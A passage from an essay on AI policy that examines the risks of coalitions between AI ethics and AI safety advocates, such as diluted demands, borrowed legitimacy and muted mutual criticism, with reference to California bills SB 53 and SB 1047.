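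Coalitions can also dilute demands by leaving out whatever divides their members. Stix and Maas say the worst outcome is for allies to agree only on a principle, such as that developers should be responsible, because they then stop debating their differences and get no useful policy in return. SB 53 avoided that problem by imposing specific duties, but it does not mention discrimination. Marcus had worried that people would forget the other harms of AI once legislators had dealt with SB 1047. An ethics group that helps to pass a safety bill has to hope that its allies will return the favour, so its beliefs about their motives matter again.

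Another risk is that one community borrows the other's legitimacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. A child-safety group's endorsement can make a bill about catastrophe look like a general protection against AI. The Stochastic Parrots researchers made a similar complaint about the pause letter. But if Ball is right, safety advocates who ally with people who dislike AI in general will lose supporters who want the technology to succeed.

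A coalition can also make people think too much alike. Stix and Maas consider differences between research communities healthy, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against forcing a synthesis that dilutes them. Open confrontation can be useful because it shows whose evidence people take seriously and who pays for the research. An ethics organisation that depends on safety groups to pass its next bill may hesitate to ask who funds them. A safety researcher who needs a union's support may say less about extinction, even if she thinks it is the greatest danger. Groups can reduce this risk by allying on one bill while staying free to criticise each other about everything else.
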